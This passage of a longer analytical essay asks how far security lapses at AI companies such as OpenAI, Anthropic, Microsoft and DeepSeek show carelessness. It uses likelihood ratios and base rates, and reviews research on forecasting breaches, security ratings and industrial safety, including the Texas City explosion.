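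| Missed alarm | None known | Test agents that reached Hugging Face | Microsoft's dismissed scanner warning |

The most recent case is Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's AI business. In *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in November that the agent was leaking confidential data and blamed its default settings. Anthropic's unsafe defaults had come from tools it used, but a company that sells a tool chooses the defaults itself, and a bad choice can cause a separate leak for every customer who doesn't change them.

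Companies keep running into unsafe defaults because each new tool comes with its own. Fixing its website perfectly would not teach Anthropic anything about Bun's defaults. Companies therefore need a habit of checking what a tool shares by default before they put private material in it.

Suppliers account for the most cases at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company had another intrusion after promising to be stricter with them. But the cases in this category are also the least alike. A breach on Mixpanel's own computers has little in common with an outdated component in a forum, except that both involved another company. There are fewer cases involving release checks, but they are stronger evidence of a repeated mistake, because the two Claude Code leaks probably had the same cause and the same simple fix.

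The row for missed alarms is the least complete. A company can miss an alarm without anyone outside finding out, so the lack of a known case at Anthropic is weak evidence that its staff act on every warning.

### Allowing for growth and scrutiny

A company's lapses can become more frequent even if it is as careful as before, or more careful. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in December 2024 to $14 billion in February 2026, according to Resilient Cyber (2026). A company growing that fast usually also adds employees, products and suppliers, and each creates new opportunities for mistakes.

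Suppose one software release in 500 includes a file that should have stayed private. A company that publishes a release every month would make this mistake about once in 42 years, while an equally careful company that publishes one every day would make it about once in 16 months. A fair comparison would use the rate of lapses per release or per supplier, but companies do not publish the figures needed to calculate it.

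More people are also looking for security lapses, and they have better tools. Nolan pointed out that AI coding tools make it much easier to search for files that a company has left exposed. Hacktron's first attempt, with an older Claude model, worked on Hacktron's own copy of the forum software but not on OpenAI's forum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and with the new model the researchers got in, although OpenAI's defences had not become any worse. Some of the intrusions in 2026 probably exploited weaknesses that would have gone unnoticed two years earlier.

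The public sees almost no evidence when a company learns from a mistake. If Anthropic now has a check that stops source maps from being published, it could catch ten of them without anyone outside the company hearing about it. Because outsiders see repeated mistakes but few of the ones a company prevented, they will tend to underestimate how much companies learn.

Growth excuses some lapses more than others. Anthropic's expansion does little to explain a second source-map leak, because an automatic check is as easy to run on the thousandth release as on the first. Growth is a better excuse for trouble with suppliers, since someone has to examine each new one separately. But it is only a partial excuse, because a company with fourteen times the revenue can hire many more reviewers.

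## When is a lapse evidence about the company that made it?

In 2023, people on an online forum argued over what the ChatGPT bug revealed about OpenAI. One writer took it as a sign that the company lacked a security mindset. In this writer's experience, a company is usually about as careful in one area as in another, so one that handles user data carelessly is probably developing its AI carelessly too. A critic disagreed completely, saying that practically any organisation with a public website could have had the same bug.

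The critic considered three ways OpenAI might have avoided the lapse and thought all of them unreasonable. Engineers could have tested every piece of outside software exhaustively, but then they would never have launched the website. They could have chosen better software, but Redis already had an excellent reputation. Or they could have given each user a separate database, but the cost would have been ridiculous.

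A defender of the first view replied that a company can withstand the failure of a component it has never examined. Few organisations had vetted Log4j, a free logging program in which a severe flaw was disclosed in 2021, but some suffered much more from it than others. Google almost certainly uses Redis too, and a mix-up like ChatGPT's would be astonishing in Gmail. The defender said OpenAI could have checked that cached data belonged to the user requesting it, vetted new versions of libraries before installing them, and tested the service under heavy load before release.

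### Would the precautions have worked?

The ownership check would have stopped the leak, and OpenAI had added one by 24 March, four days after the incident. A company that can add a check that quickly could have added it earlier, so the critic was wrong to think that only absurd measures would have helped, which settles part of the dispute.

We can't judge OpenAI by the missing check without knowing how many careful companies had a similar one in March 2023, and nobody in the argument had any figures. OpenAI called its new checks "redundant", meaning that they do nothing as long as everything else works. Such safeguards are easy to leave out, and people see their value much more clearly after an accident. South Korea's privacy commission concluded that OpenAI had taken the measures people generally expect, which suggests that many companies didn't have such a check.

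Vetting library upgrades would probably have helped less. The defender proposed adopting a new version of a library only if it fixed a security flaw, had been in use for some time, or had passed a careful review. But OpenAI traced the surge in cancelled requests to a change in its own server, and never said it had recently upgraded the library.

A load test of that server change might well have caught the problem. Most mix-ups ended in an error, so engineers running realistic traffic through the new version could have seen errors rise, even without knowing that users' data was getting mixed up.

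The defender called the missing precautions only limited evidence about OpenAI's management. The two sides therefore disagreed less than it seemed, since they differed only on whether the bug revealed a little or nothing.

### How far one lapse should move an opinion

A *likelihood ratio* expresses this disagreement as a number. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a company is careless, and the observation is a lapse. Multiplying someone's earlier odds that the company is careless by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after learning of the lapse.

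The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose someone thinks a company is as likely to be careless as careful, and that 30% of careless companies and 25% of careful ones have a certain kind of lapse in a given year. If the company has such a lapse, the odds that it is careless become 30 to 25, or 1.2 to 1, so the probability rises from 50% to about 55%. If only 10% of careful companies have such a lapse, the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability rises to 75%.

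Careless companies have the lapse equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often careful companies have it. The critic was therefore right to ask what other organisations would have done. If every company is equally likely to have the lapse, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

The result also depends on the earlier opinion. Someone who gave only a 10% chance that the company was careless would raise that to 25% after a lapse with a ratio of 3. A year without a lapse is evidence of care, but weaker. At the rates that give this ratio, 70% of careless companies and 90% of careful ones have no lapse in a year, so a clean year lowers the probability of carelessness from 50% to about 44%.

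The forum writer wanted to draw a conclusion about AI development, which requires a further inference from how a company treats user data to how it treats model weights. Suppose that 60% of companies that are careless with user data are also careless with weights, compared with 40% of those that are careful with user data. A lapse that raises the probability of carelessness with user data from 50% to 75% then raises the probability of carelessness with weights from 50% to only 55%. The lapse multiplies the odds of carelessness by 3 for user data but by only about 1.2 for weights. If care were perfectly uniform across a company, the probability for weights would also rise to 75%, and if care with user data had no connection to care with weights, it would stay at 50%. Statistical studies of whether small failures predict large ones could help replace these invented percentages.

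### Why several lapses may count as one

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several lapses is valid only if each lapse would be just as informative to somebody who already knew about the others, which isn't true of lapses with a common cause. When it is valid, two lapses with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9, and three have a combined ratio of 27, which would take someone from even odds to a probability of 96%.

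In January 2026 an independent researcher called Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app from the developer Codeway. 404 Media traced the exposure to a misconfiguration involving Google's Firebase, a platform for building apps. By default, Firebase made it easy for anyone to register as an "authenticated" user and reach an app's stored data. Codeway corrected the mistake across all its apps within hours of Harry's report, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. The developer had probably made one bad choice and copied it from app to app, so the affected apps are weak evidence of separate failures.

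Suppose the first exposed app is three times as likely at a careless company as at a careful one, a likelihood ratio of 3. A second app built the same way is then very likely to be exposed too, say with a probability of 90% at a careless company and 85% at a careful one. The second exposure therefore has a ratio of only about 1.06. Together the two have a ratio of about 3.2, which moves even odds that the company is careless to 76%, compared with 75% after the first exposure alone.

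When two lapses share a cause, the second is stronger evidence of carelessness if the company learned of the cause in between, because a careful company would usually have removed it rather than fixing only the first symptom. Ten apps exposed on the same day by one cause are roughly one lapse, but if the same cause exposes a second app a year after the company repaired the first, that is strong evidence of carelessness.

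### What makes a lapse informative

Some details of a lapse raise the likelihood ratio because they rarely appear in lapses at careful companies. One is that the missing precaution was obvious and would have taken little time or money. Careful companies nearly always take such precautions, whereas careful and careless companies alike go without those that take a great deal of either. Some easy precautions aren't obvious, and missing one of those is weaker evidence. Checking whose data a cache returns is an example, because only someone who expects the cache to fail would think of it, while anyone setting up a database knows that it needs a password.

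A lapse's duration matters because every review that misses a mistake is another failure. Suppose a careful company's quarterly reviews find half of the remaining mistakes each time, while a careless company's find a tenth. After one quarter, 50% of the careful company's mistakes and 90% of the careless company's remain, a ratio of 1.8. After a year, about 6% and 66% remain, a ratio of more than 10. This assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the mistake. If every review relies on the same list and the list omits the mistake, four reviews are hardly more likely to find it than one.

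A company that ignored an alarm can't excuse the lapse by saying nobody knew. But the lapse is weaker evidence of carelessness if the staff receive many false alarms, because even careful people will sometimes dismiss a real warning among a thousand useless ones.

How much a lapse says about a company also depends on who found it and how hard they had to look. A company that finds its own mistake has shown that its monitoring works. If an outsider finds a lapse with a simple search, the company could have run the same search first. A lapse that took specialists months to find reflects much less badly on the company.

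Recurrence is informative for the reason already given. The company's response is informative if it fixes the cause as well as the exposure itself. But customers and journalists are watching, so even a careless company may respond well at first. Slow responses are more revealing. TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online* reports that researchers found 346,381 files, including passports and medical records, in an open storage account belonging to the start-up WotNot. The account stayed open for more than two months after their first warning.

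### Scoring the four cases

The table rates how strongly each of these details points to carelessness in the four best-known cases.

| | ChatGPT bug | Microsoft's link | DeepSeek's database | OpenAI break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precaution | Moderate: a cheap check, but easy to overlook | Strong: three settings on a web page | Strong: a password | Unknown |
| Duration | Weak: about nine hours | Strong: nearly three years | Unknown | Unknown |
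| Ignored alarm | Weak: probable errors in the server's records | Strong: a dismissed scanner warning | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who found it | Moderate: users | Moderate: an outside firm, by scanning | Strong: an outside firm, within minutes | Unknown |
| Recurrence | None known | Strong: similar links elsewhere | None known | Unclear: possibly another serious incident in 2023 |
| Response | In the company's favour: a specific new check | Mostly in its favour: quick and fairly candid | Mixed: very quick, but no explanation | Moderate: told staff and the board, but not the FBI |

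The ChatGPT bug warrants a ratio only a little above 1, probably about 1.2, because a subtle fault in respected software caused it and OpenAI's repair went beyond fixing that fault. The main point against the company is that users noticed the problem before its engineers did.

Microsoft's link is the most informative of the four, and a ratio of 3 or more seems fair. Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak offered a partial defence, telling The Record that with so many teams sharing huge amounts of data, such cases are "increasingly hard to monitor and avoid". That is a good excuse for the researcher who made the link, but not for dismissing the scanner's warning. The dismissal is also stronger evidence about Microsoft as a whole than the link's settings are, because the scanner covered all the company's public code, while a small research group configured the link.

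Trend Micro also found similar links for Microsoft's PC Manager, which makes the case worse. One was in the public catalogue that WinGet, a Windows installation tool, uses to find programs, and the other was behind the download button on Microsoft's site. They had identical permissions and expired ten days apart in March 2024, so they probably came from the same procedure and should count as one lapse.

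That lapse came from a different part of Microsoft than the research link, and its timing reflects poorly on the company. The earliest of these links appeared in the WinGet catalogue on 4 November 2022. The link that Trend Micro examined there led to a file whose name contained the date 18 September 2023. Microsoft published its account of the research link that same day and said its scanner was now properly reporting all overly permissive tokens in its public code. The WinGet catalogue is part of that code. The scanner may have flagged the link shortly before or after Trend Micro reported it, but neither company has said whether it did. Even so, about three months after Wiz's warning, Microsoft was still publishing download links that let strangers replace its software.

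Multiplying a separate ratio for each "strong" in Microsoft's column would be a mistake, because the duration, the ignored alarm and the outside discovery partly reflect one failure. If somebody had acted on the scanner's warning, the exposure might have been much shorter and Wiz might never have found it. Without a list of tokens in Azure, repeated reviews of the storage account could have missed the link, which also weakens the inference from three years of exposure.

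DeepSeek's exposed database probably belongs between the two. Leaving a database without a password is a very basic mistake, and any competent outsider could have found it. But many of the details are missing, and the company had become world-famous within weeks, so one engineer's hurried change could explain everything Wiz saw.

The break-in at OpenAI is hard to score as evidence of operational rigor. Without knowing how the intruder got in, we can't tell whether a careful company would have kept them out, so the likelihood ratio should stay close to 1. OpenAI's silence about the break-in is evidence about its candour, which is a separate quality, because a company can hide or disclose a break-in however well it protects its systems.

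### How common are such lapses?

The critic on the forum assumed that lapses like OpenAI's could happen to anyone. Testing that assumption requires a *base rate*, the frequency of something in a whole comparison group. A high base rate also limits how much a lapse can reveal about the company that made it.

The most relevant figure comes from Wiz's *Exposure Report*, a 2025 survey of the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Wiz searched GitHub for credentials that the companies had published by accident and found verified ones at 65% of the companies. The report's summary gives this as a share of 50 companies, which would be 32.5 companies. But Wiz later explains that it left out the few companies with no presence on GitHub, so the real number is probably about 30 out of somewhat fewer than 50.

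Wiz searched much harder than an ordinary scanner. It went through the full history of the companies' code, deleted copies of it, the logs of automated tasks and snippets that programmers had shared. It also identified employees and searched their personal public projects. One company had no public projects and only 14 members on GitHub, but still had a leak. The 65% is therefore the share of companies at which a determined specialist could find a leak. It counts credentials that employees published from their own accounts, and it mixes trivial keys with serious ones, such as a token that opened about a thousand private models.

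Suppose half of these companies are careless. For 65% of all the companies to have leaked a credential, at least 30% of the careful ones must have leaked one, even if every careless one did. The likelihood ratio is then at most 100/30, or about 3.3, and the probability that a leaking company is careless is at most 77%. The true figure is probably much lower, since some careless companies must have avoided a leak by luck. One leaked credential at a leading AI company is therefore only modest evidence that the company is careless.

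A common lapse can still be avoidable. One company in the survey had 60 public projects and 28 members on GitHub, and Wiz found no leaks. Wiz thought the company probably managed its credentials well, and took this as a sign that growth doesn't make leaks inevitable. But this is only one company, and it may have been lucky.

How companies handled Wiz's reports of their leaks may distinguish them better than the leaks do. Almost half of the reports either failed to reach the company or got no response, while LangChain and ElevenLabs, two well-known AI companies, fixed their leaks promptly. If about half of companies answer such reports, a failure to answer can be more informative than a leak, which is a mistake most of them make.

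Open databases like DeepSeek's need a different comparison. In September 2026 the security company UpGuard reported that anyone could read the contents of 16,326 databases on Supabase, a service that stores data for websites and apps. *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the researchers found them. They collected about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase and took each project's address and public key from its website's code. Then they tested whether the key let them read a table called "users". If there was no such table, the database sometimes returned the name of another that they could read.

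Supabase intends these keys to be public, so their exposure was not a leak of secrets. The database is supposed to limit what each visitor can read, but the developers of these apps had not set those limits properly. Loupia (2026) reported in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that more than half of the open databases appeared to hold personal information, and that UpGuard partly blamed apps built by AI coding agents. An agent can produce an app that works for its owner but does not restrict what strangers can read.

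That is about one open database for every 18 domains, or 5%, though several domains can share one database and the test would have missed some open tables. Other counts are higher. Harry, who had found the exposed messages in Chat & Ask AI, tested 200 iPhone apps for the same Firebase mistake and found it in 103. *Intruder finds exposed MySQL databases in 26% of firms* (Mitchell, 2026) bases its figure on more than 3,000 customers of the security company Intruder. But it counts any database that outsiders could reach over the internet, and many of those may still have required a password. DeepSeek's did not, so the 26% makes its mistake look more common than it was.

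These rates also mix very different organisations. Many of the Supabase apps probably had only one or two developers. If 5% of such apps leave a database open, the rate among companies with professional engineers should be lower, and the same mistake would be stronger evidence about one of those companies. The forum argument depended on this choice of comparison group. The critic compared OpenAI with everyone who had ever built a website, and the defender compared it with Google. Neither comparison fits very well, because OpenAI in March 2023 was a small company with one of the fastest-growing services in the world.

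A rare lapse is strong evidence that a company is careless only if careless companies account for most of the cases. Lightning strikes few houses, but a strike is little evidence of whether the owner is careful. The ChatGPT bug may have been rare in the same way, since it required both an obscure fault and a sudden rise in cancelled requests.

Base rates can also go out of date quickly. Sabin (2026) reported in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that the amount of AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet grew by 63% in nine months, according to the internet-scanning company Censys. Some of that growth must come from there being more AI systems, so it doesn't show that the average company became more careless.

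An exposure at 302.ai in October 2026 shows why a large number can't replace a rate. The company passes customers' requests to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the research outlet Cybernews found 17.6 million of the company's files, totaling 22.72 terabytes, in a Microsoft Azure storage account open to anyone. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. 302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it, and the researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied it.

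The case shows that large exposures of this kind were still happening more than three years after Microsoft's. It doesn't show how often they happen, because nobody counted the similar companies whose storage was closed. The open storage belonged to 302.ai, so the case isn't evidence against OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. A customer who thinks of the service as "using Claude" may blame the wrong company because they never considered who else stores the conversation.

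### Which lapses the public hears about

Even a good base rate covers only the lapses that somebody found and reported, and companies differ a great deal in how much they disclose. Suppose a careful company has two lapses a year and discloses 90% of them, while a careless company has four and discloses 30%. On average, the public would hear of 1.8 lapses a year at the careful company and 1.2 at the careless one, so the careless company would look safer.

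The reversal happens because the careful company has half as many lapses as the careless one but is three times as likely to announce each lapse. If there were equal numbers of both kinds of company, the careless ones would account for only 40% of announced lapses. A voluntary announcement would then be slight evidence that a company is careful, even though the lapse itself is evidence that it is careless.

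Outside researchers can correct this by finding the lapses that companies hide. In the example, the careful company hides 0.2 lapses a year and the careless one hides 2.8. If researchers find about 23% of the hidden lapses at each company, the two public records show the same number of lapses. If they find a larger share, the careless company correctly looks worse.

But researchers don't search every company equally. Wiz sampled AI companies from a list of famous ones, and it had also looked at DeepSeek because of its fame. Suppose researchers find half of the lapses a careful but famous company hides, and only a tenth of those a careless but obscure one hides. The public then hears of 1.9 lapses a year at the careful company and about 1.5 at the careless one, so the careful company again looks worse.

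Automated scans such as UpGuard's reduce this distortion, because they start from every site that uses a certain product, famous or not. But each scan finds only one type of mistake, so UpGuard's would have missed the ChatGPT bug, Microsoft's link and the break-in at OpenAI.

The security company Dragos has tried a broader approach that doesn't depend on companies' honesty, summarised in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained web addresses found nowhere else and decoy credentials that would alert Dragos if someone tried them. Outsiders opened some of the addresses and used credentials for Amazon's cloud service. Dragos concluded that intruders had compromised some providers, and that some companies running models for online marketplaces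 had read customers' prompts without permission.

Researchers who sent the same number of decoys to every service could compare companies on roughly equal terms, including companies that had never admitted to a lapse or didn't know they had had one. They would still miss a thief who copied the prompts but never used the decoys.

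## Do small security failures predict large ones?

Researchers have tested this on thousands of organisations, mostly by checking whether those with visible signs of poor security later reported more breaches, and generally they did. But most of the breaches in these studies were ordinary, and a pattern across thousands of organisations can still be a poor guide to any one of them.

### Forecasting breaches from outside

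In the best-known test, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast which organisations would suffer a security incident, using only what outsiders can measure.

They collected 258 measurements for each organisation's network. Five were signs of mismanagement, such as mail servers that forward anyone's messages and websites with security certificates that browsers don't trust. Another 180 were daily counts of the organisation's internet addresses that appeared on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning other networks. Addresses on these lists often belong to machines that somebody has already taken over. Another 72 summarised how these counts changed over time, including how long each bad spell lasted and how often a new one began. The last measurement was the size of the network.

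The team then took more than 1,000 incidents from three public collections of reports, covering August 2013 to December 2014. For comparison, it drew random samples from about 2.9 million networks with no reported incident. It used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their outputs into a risk score. The team trained it on roughly the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half, using measurements taken before each incident.

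At one alarm threshold, the program flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of those that didn't. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 88% and 4%. The team compared forecasts made a month ahead and a year ahead in only one database, where they worked about equally well.

The five signs of mismanagement most resemble an open database or a careless link, but on their own they predicted worst, behind even the size of the network. They were useful only when combined with the other measurements. The best predictor on its own was the group of 72 measurements of how the blacklist counts changed, which largely reflects how fast an organisation cleans up its infected machines. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and processes have the most predictive power because they change slowly. If so, Microsoft's dismissal of the scanner warning is more informative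 than the bad link that triggered the warning.

The mismanagement data came from an earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues' *On the Mismanagement and Maliciousness of Networks* (2014), which found that badly managed networks also tended to send out more malicious traffic. The correlation was 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is strong for this kind of data, but it links one small failure (a badly configured server) to another (an infected machine).

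Few of the incidents in the 2015 study were large, either. The biggest of its three databases contributed about 700 incidents. Of these, 368 were attacks on web applications and only 16 were classed as espionage, although another 213 had too little detail to classify. The other two databases mostly recorded defaced websites and attempts to knock sites offline.

The team checked its scores for the five top data breaches of 2014. The program would have flagged four and narrowly missed the fifth, at the retailer Target. This result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Home Depot only just reached the threshold and the score shown for JP Morgan Chase appears to belong to a hosting company that the bank used.

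### What an alarm means for one company

A flagged company's chance of a breach depends on how common breaches are, so a 90% detection rate does not imply a 90% chance. The table applies the same rates, 90% detection and 10% false alarms, to 10,000 companies.

| | If 1% suffer a breach in a year | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that suffer a breach | 100 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 900 |
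| Flagged, but no breach | 990 | 900 |
| Risk for a flagged company | 8.3% | 50% |
| Risk for an unflagged company | 0.1% | 1.2% |

When breaches are rare, false alarms from the many safe companies far outnumber correct ones. In the first column, eleven of every twelve flagged companies get through the year without a breach. Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, because many organisations never report their breaches, as the 2015 paper acknowledges.

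Such a forecast can still be useful to an insurer. In the first column, flagged companies have about 75 times the breach rate of unflagged ones, so an insurer with thousands of customers could profit by charging the flagged ones more. But someone deciding whether to trust one AI company can't average the results over many companies.

The alarm is based on 258 measurements and multiplies the odds of a breach by nine (its likelihood ratio). A single open database should raise those odds much less.

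The ratio would probably also shrink in a comparison between AI companies. The 2015 study compared its victims with a random selection of holders of internet address blocks, including many small organisations that few attackers would target. Height predicts basketball ability well in the general population but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Leading AI companies are likewise all famous, fast-growing and attractive to attackers, so any part of the forecast that came from these qualities can't help to rank them.

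Three of the same researchers, Sarabi, Karir and Liu, describe a newer model in *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025). They point out that many organisations now rent their computing from cloud providers and have no network of their own to scan, so they instead recorded the technologies that each organisation's website used, from its content management system to its advertising trackers. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a model trained on general incidents caught 78% of them, and one trained on ransomware (attacks that lock up a victim's files for money) caught 60.5% of those.

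Sarabi and colleagues' models did worse when tested on a different kind of incident from the one they were trained on. A model trained on ransomware had an 86.7% chance of giving a random ransomware victim a higher risk score than a random non-victim, compared with 79.3% for a model trained on general incidents. Both kinds of incident were mostly criminal attacks, so accuracy could easily drop more when predicting attacks by an intelligence service.

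### Ratings and insurance claims

Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell similar forecasts. According to *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026), they combine publicly visible evidence, such as exposed services, into a score that customers use to choose suppliers and that insurers use to assess risk.

The most direct test of such a score is *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. It compared Bitsight's ratings of 12,000 organisations at the start of each year from 2018 to 2021 with the attacks they reported to their insurers during that year. Organisations in the lowest band of ratings were 4.8 times as likely to report an attack as those in the highest.

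The relative difference is large, but most of the lowest-rated organisations still reported no attack in a given year. On average, only 2.35% of all organisations reported one. The highest-rated group must have been below that average, so the rate in the lowest-rated group was at most about 11%.

The measure most closely tied to attacks was how quickly an organisation installed security updates. The overall rating ranked only fifth, because the formula gave the most predictive components too little weight. This agrees with the 2015 result that an organisation's speed in dealing with known problems matters more than whether it has any.

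Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer. Bitsight supplied the ratings, and the report recommends using them. Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh McLennan partners with BitSight to bolster cybersecurity* says the broker would use Bitsight's platform and the two would do joint research. But Marsh McLennan kept its claims data to itself, so Bitsight couldn't have tuned its scores to fit that data.

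The academic studies have such ties too. The 2015 paper had two authors affiliated with QuadMetrics, which sold risk ratings, although public money from the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security supported the work. The 2025 paper has one author who works for a risk-analytics firm.

More seriously, Marsh McLennan's report describes no adjustment for organisation size. Gallagher (2022), another insurance broker, found that a company's revenue predicted claims better than anything else, and that only a small share of the data from outside scans improved the prediction. The speed of security updates was again the best technical predictor.

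### Do attackers simply prefer large companies?

A large company has more servers, so it will have more badly configured ones. It also has more money and data, so more people attack it. Companies with more visible mistakes would then also have more breaches, even if no attacker ever got in through those mistakes.

Company size can also hide the benefit of security spending. Large companies spend more on security and suffer more attacks, which can make the spending look harmful. *SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of research on cyber risk, shows how simple comparisons produce such false results, including some in which organisations that installed updates had more break-ins. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a set of slides presented to American insurance regulators, quotes the review's conclusion about which security measures reduce harm: "Actionable answers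 are unavailable based on current evidence."

In their review, Woods and Böhme found that an organisation's level of security helped to explain break-ins once researchers allowed for how exposed it was and how much attackers wanted to get in, especially when a study measured security in several ways at once. European Commission funding supported the paper, so they had less reason than an insurer to favour a particular product.

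The best answer to the problem of size comes from a government survey in Israel. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 firms that knew about security guidance the government issued in 2017. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. One reason is that firms often buy protection after an attack, and the survey didn't record when they bought it.

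The researchers addressed this with an instrumental variable, which had to be a fact about each firm that affected its precautions but had no other connection with whether anyone attacked it. They used whether the firm had fully followed the 2017 guidance. Firms that had took more precautions, and 42% of them had to deal with an attack in the following survey period, compared with 49% of the others. After also allowing for size, industry and internet use, the researchers estimated that six basic precautions, including prompt updates and two-factor login, cut the yearly chance of an incident at the riskiest firms from 80% to 42%.

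The technique works only if following the guidance has no other link to attacks, which is doubtful. A firm that works through 140 pages of government advice is probably careful in ways that no survey measures, and Gandal and colleagues interpret full compliance as a sign of vigilance. The estimate may therefore include the effect of this broader carefulness as well as that of the six precautions. That would be a problem for someone choosing security products, but it matters less for judging a company's operational rigor, because the broader habit is what an outsider wants to detect. The survey also counted attempted attacks that a firm's staff had to handle, so an "incident" could be quite minor.

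Daniel Woods returned to the subject with Sezaneh Seymour of the insurer Coalition in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), which compares 18 studies, eleven from industry. Size still mattered a great deal. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in how much criminals abused its services, while dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

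Woods and Seymour nevertheless found that two measures ranked near the top in study after study: reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach and installing updates quickly. Carrying out a measure well seemed to matter more than simply adopting it. Two-factor login, for instance, prevented about 99% of takeovers in a study of individual Microsoft accounts, but it was the least effective of eleven measures in a Marsh study of whole organisations, perhaps because many had introduced it patchily.

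These results favour the idea that routine carefulness prevents breaches. They are more believable because they come partly from industry, and a vendor gains little from finding that customers should install free updates. But the studies mostly cover what scanners can detect from outside, and contain little about internal controls, which matter most for an asset that should never be reachable from the internet.

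The number of incidents can be a poor measure of how well firms are protected. *The drivers of cyber risk* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 100,000 incidents for the Bank for International Settlements. It found that financial firms suffered more attacks than firms in other sectors but lost less on average, which it attributed to heavier spending on security. Ranking sectors by number of attacks would have placed finance among the worst protected. The security company Trend Micro's risk index may have a similar limitation. *A Data-Driven View of Cyber Risk Structure* (Matsukawa) examined 2,014 of the company's customers and reported that organisations with similar scores had suffered very different amounts of damage.

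### Heinrich's ratio and the Texas City explosion

The debate over whether small failures predict large ones is much older in industrial safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

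Safety researchers have disputed this ever since. Nobody can check the records Heinrich used, and later studies found other ratios, which vary with the industry and the type of accident. A fall from a roof, for example, kills far more often than a fall in an office. The reasoning would be flawed even if the ratio were exact. Suppose most minor injuries at a factory are cuts on the packing line, and the main danger to life is the boiler. Issuing gloves could halve the number of injuries, and so change the ratio, without making anyone safer from an explosion.

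The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 showed how badly this can mislead. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A gauge gave a false reading and an alarm failed to sound. Liquid poured out of a vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

BP's injury rates had been improving. An independent panel that BP set up under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that the company had mistaken those rates for evidence of acceptable process safety at its American refineries. Process safety means keeping dangerous substances under control. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents, and the measures that prevent those, such as boots and handrails, don't stop a tower from overflowing.

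But the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Texas City explosion, found that flammable material had escaped from the same vent stack in eight earlier serious incidents. Liquid had also risen too high in the tower during most earlier start-ups. These events involved the same gauges, alarms and procedures as the explosion, so they were a far better warning than the injury rate.

### When two failures depend on the same safeguards

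A small failure predicts a large one when both depend on the same safeguards. Suppose a thief can steal a company's model weights only if three safeguards are all broken, and each independently has a 10% chance of being broken. The chance that the weights can be stolen is then one in 1,000. If a lapse reveals that one of the three is broken, the chance rises to one in 100. If the lapse is instead in a fourth safeguard that protects only the website, the chance stays at one in 1,000.

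Real safeguards are rarely so independent, because the same managers and staff look after many of them. Suppose instead that one company in ten is careless, and that each safeguard is out of order 40% of the time at a careless company and 5% of the time at a careful one. These figures are also invented, but they show how the two effects combine.

| What an outsider has learned | Chance that all three safeguards on the weights are out of order |
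|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% |
| The website's separate safeguard failed | 3.0% |
| One of the three safeguards on the weights failed | 7.7% |

Even the unrelated lapse raises the chance of a large failure, because it raises the chance that the company is one of the careless ones from 10% to 47%. This illustrates the view that care is a company-wide trait. If all companies were equally careful, the second row would be no higher than the first. The lapse in a shared safeguard raises the chance of a large failure by more because it also removes one of the obstacles to such a failure.

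The same test is a better way to sort the lapses at AI companies than their size or publicity. The ChatGPT bug occurred because nothing checked whose data the cache had returned, and such a check plays no part in protecting model weights from theft. The bug may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of subscribers, who had good reason to care, but it is weak evidence about the security of weights, just as the slips and falls at Texas City were weak evidence about the risk of an explosion.

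Microsoft's dismissed scanner warning is more like the overfilled tower, because the company would depend on the same scanner, and on someone acting on its warning, if an employee published a key to a store of valuable models.

The leak of Claude Code's source falls between the two. A check on what goes into a software package wouldn't protect a private model's weights, which never go into one. But the lapse would be a serious warning if the rules that left the source archive open to the public also governed the storage that holds the weights, and a weak one if the weights sit in a separate system with its own rules. Outsiders generally don't know which safeguards a company's systems share, so they can't judge this with much confidence. The company can, and probably should after every lapse.

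### Too few developers and too few thefts

No study has tested whether small security failures predict the theft of model weights. The 2015 forecast needed more than 1,000 incidents, whereas RAND knew of only one or two leaks of leading models. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so even with a perfect record of their small lapses, researchers would have almost no large ones to compare them with.

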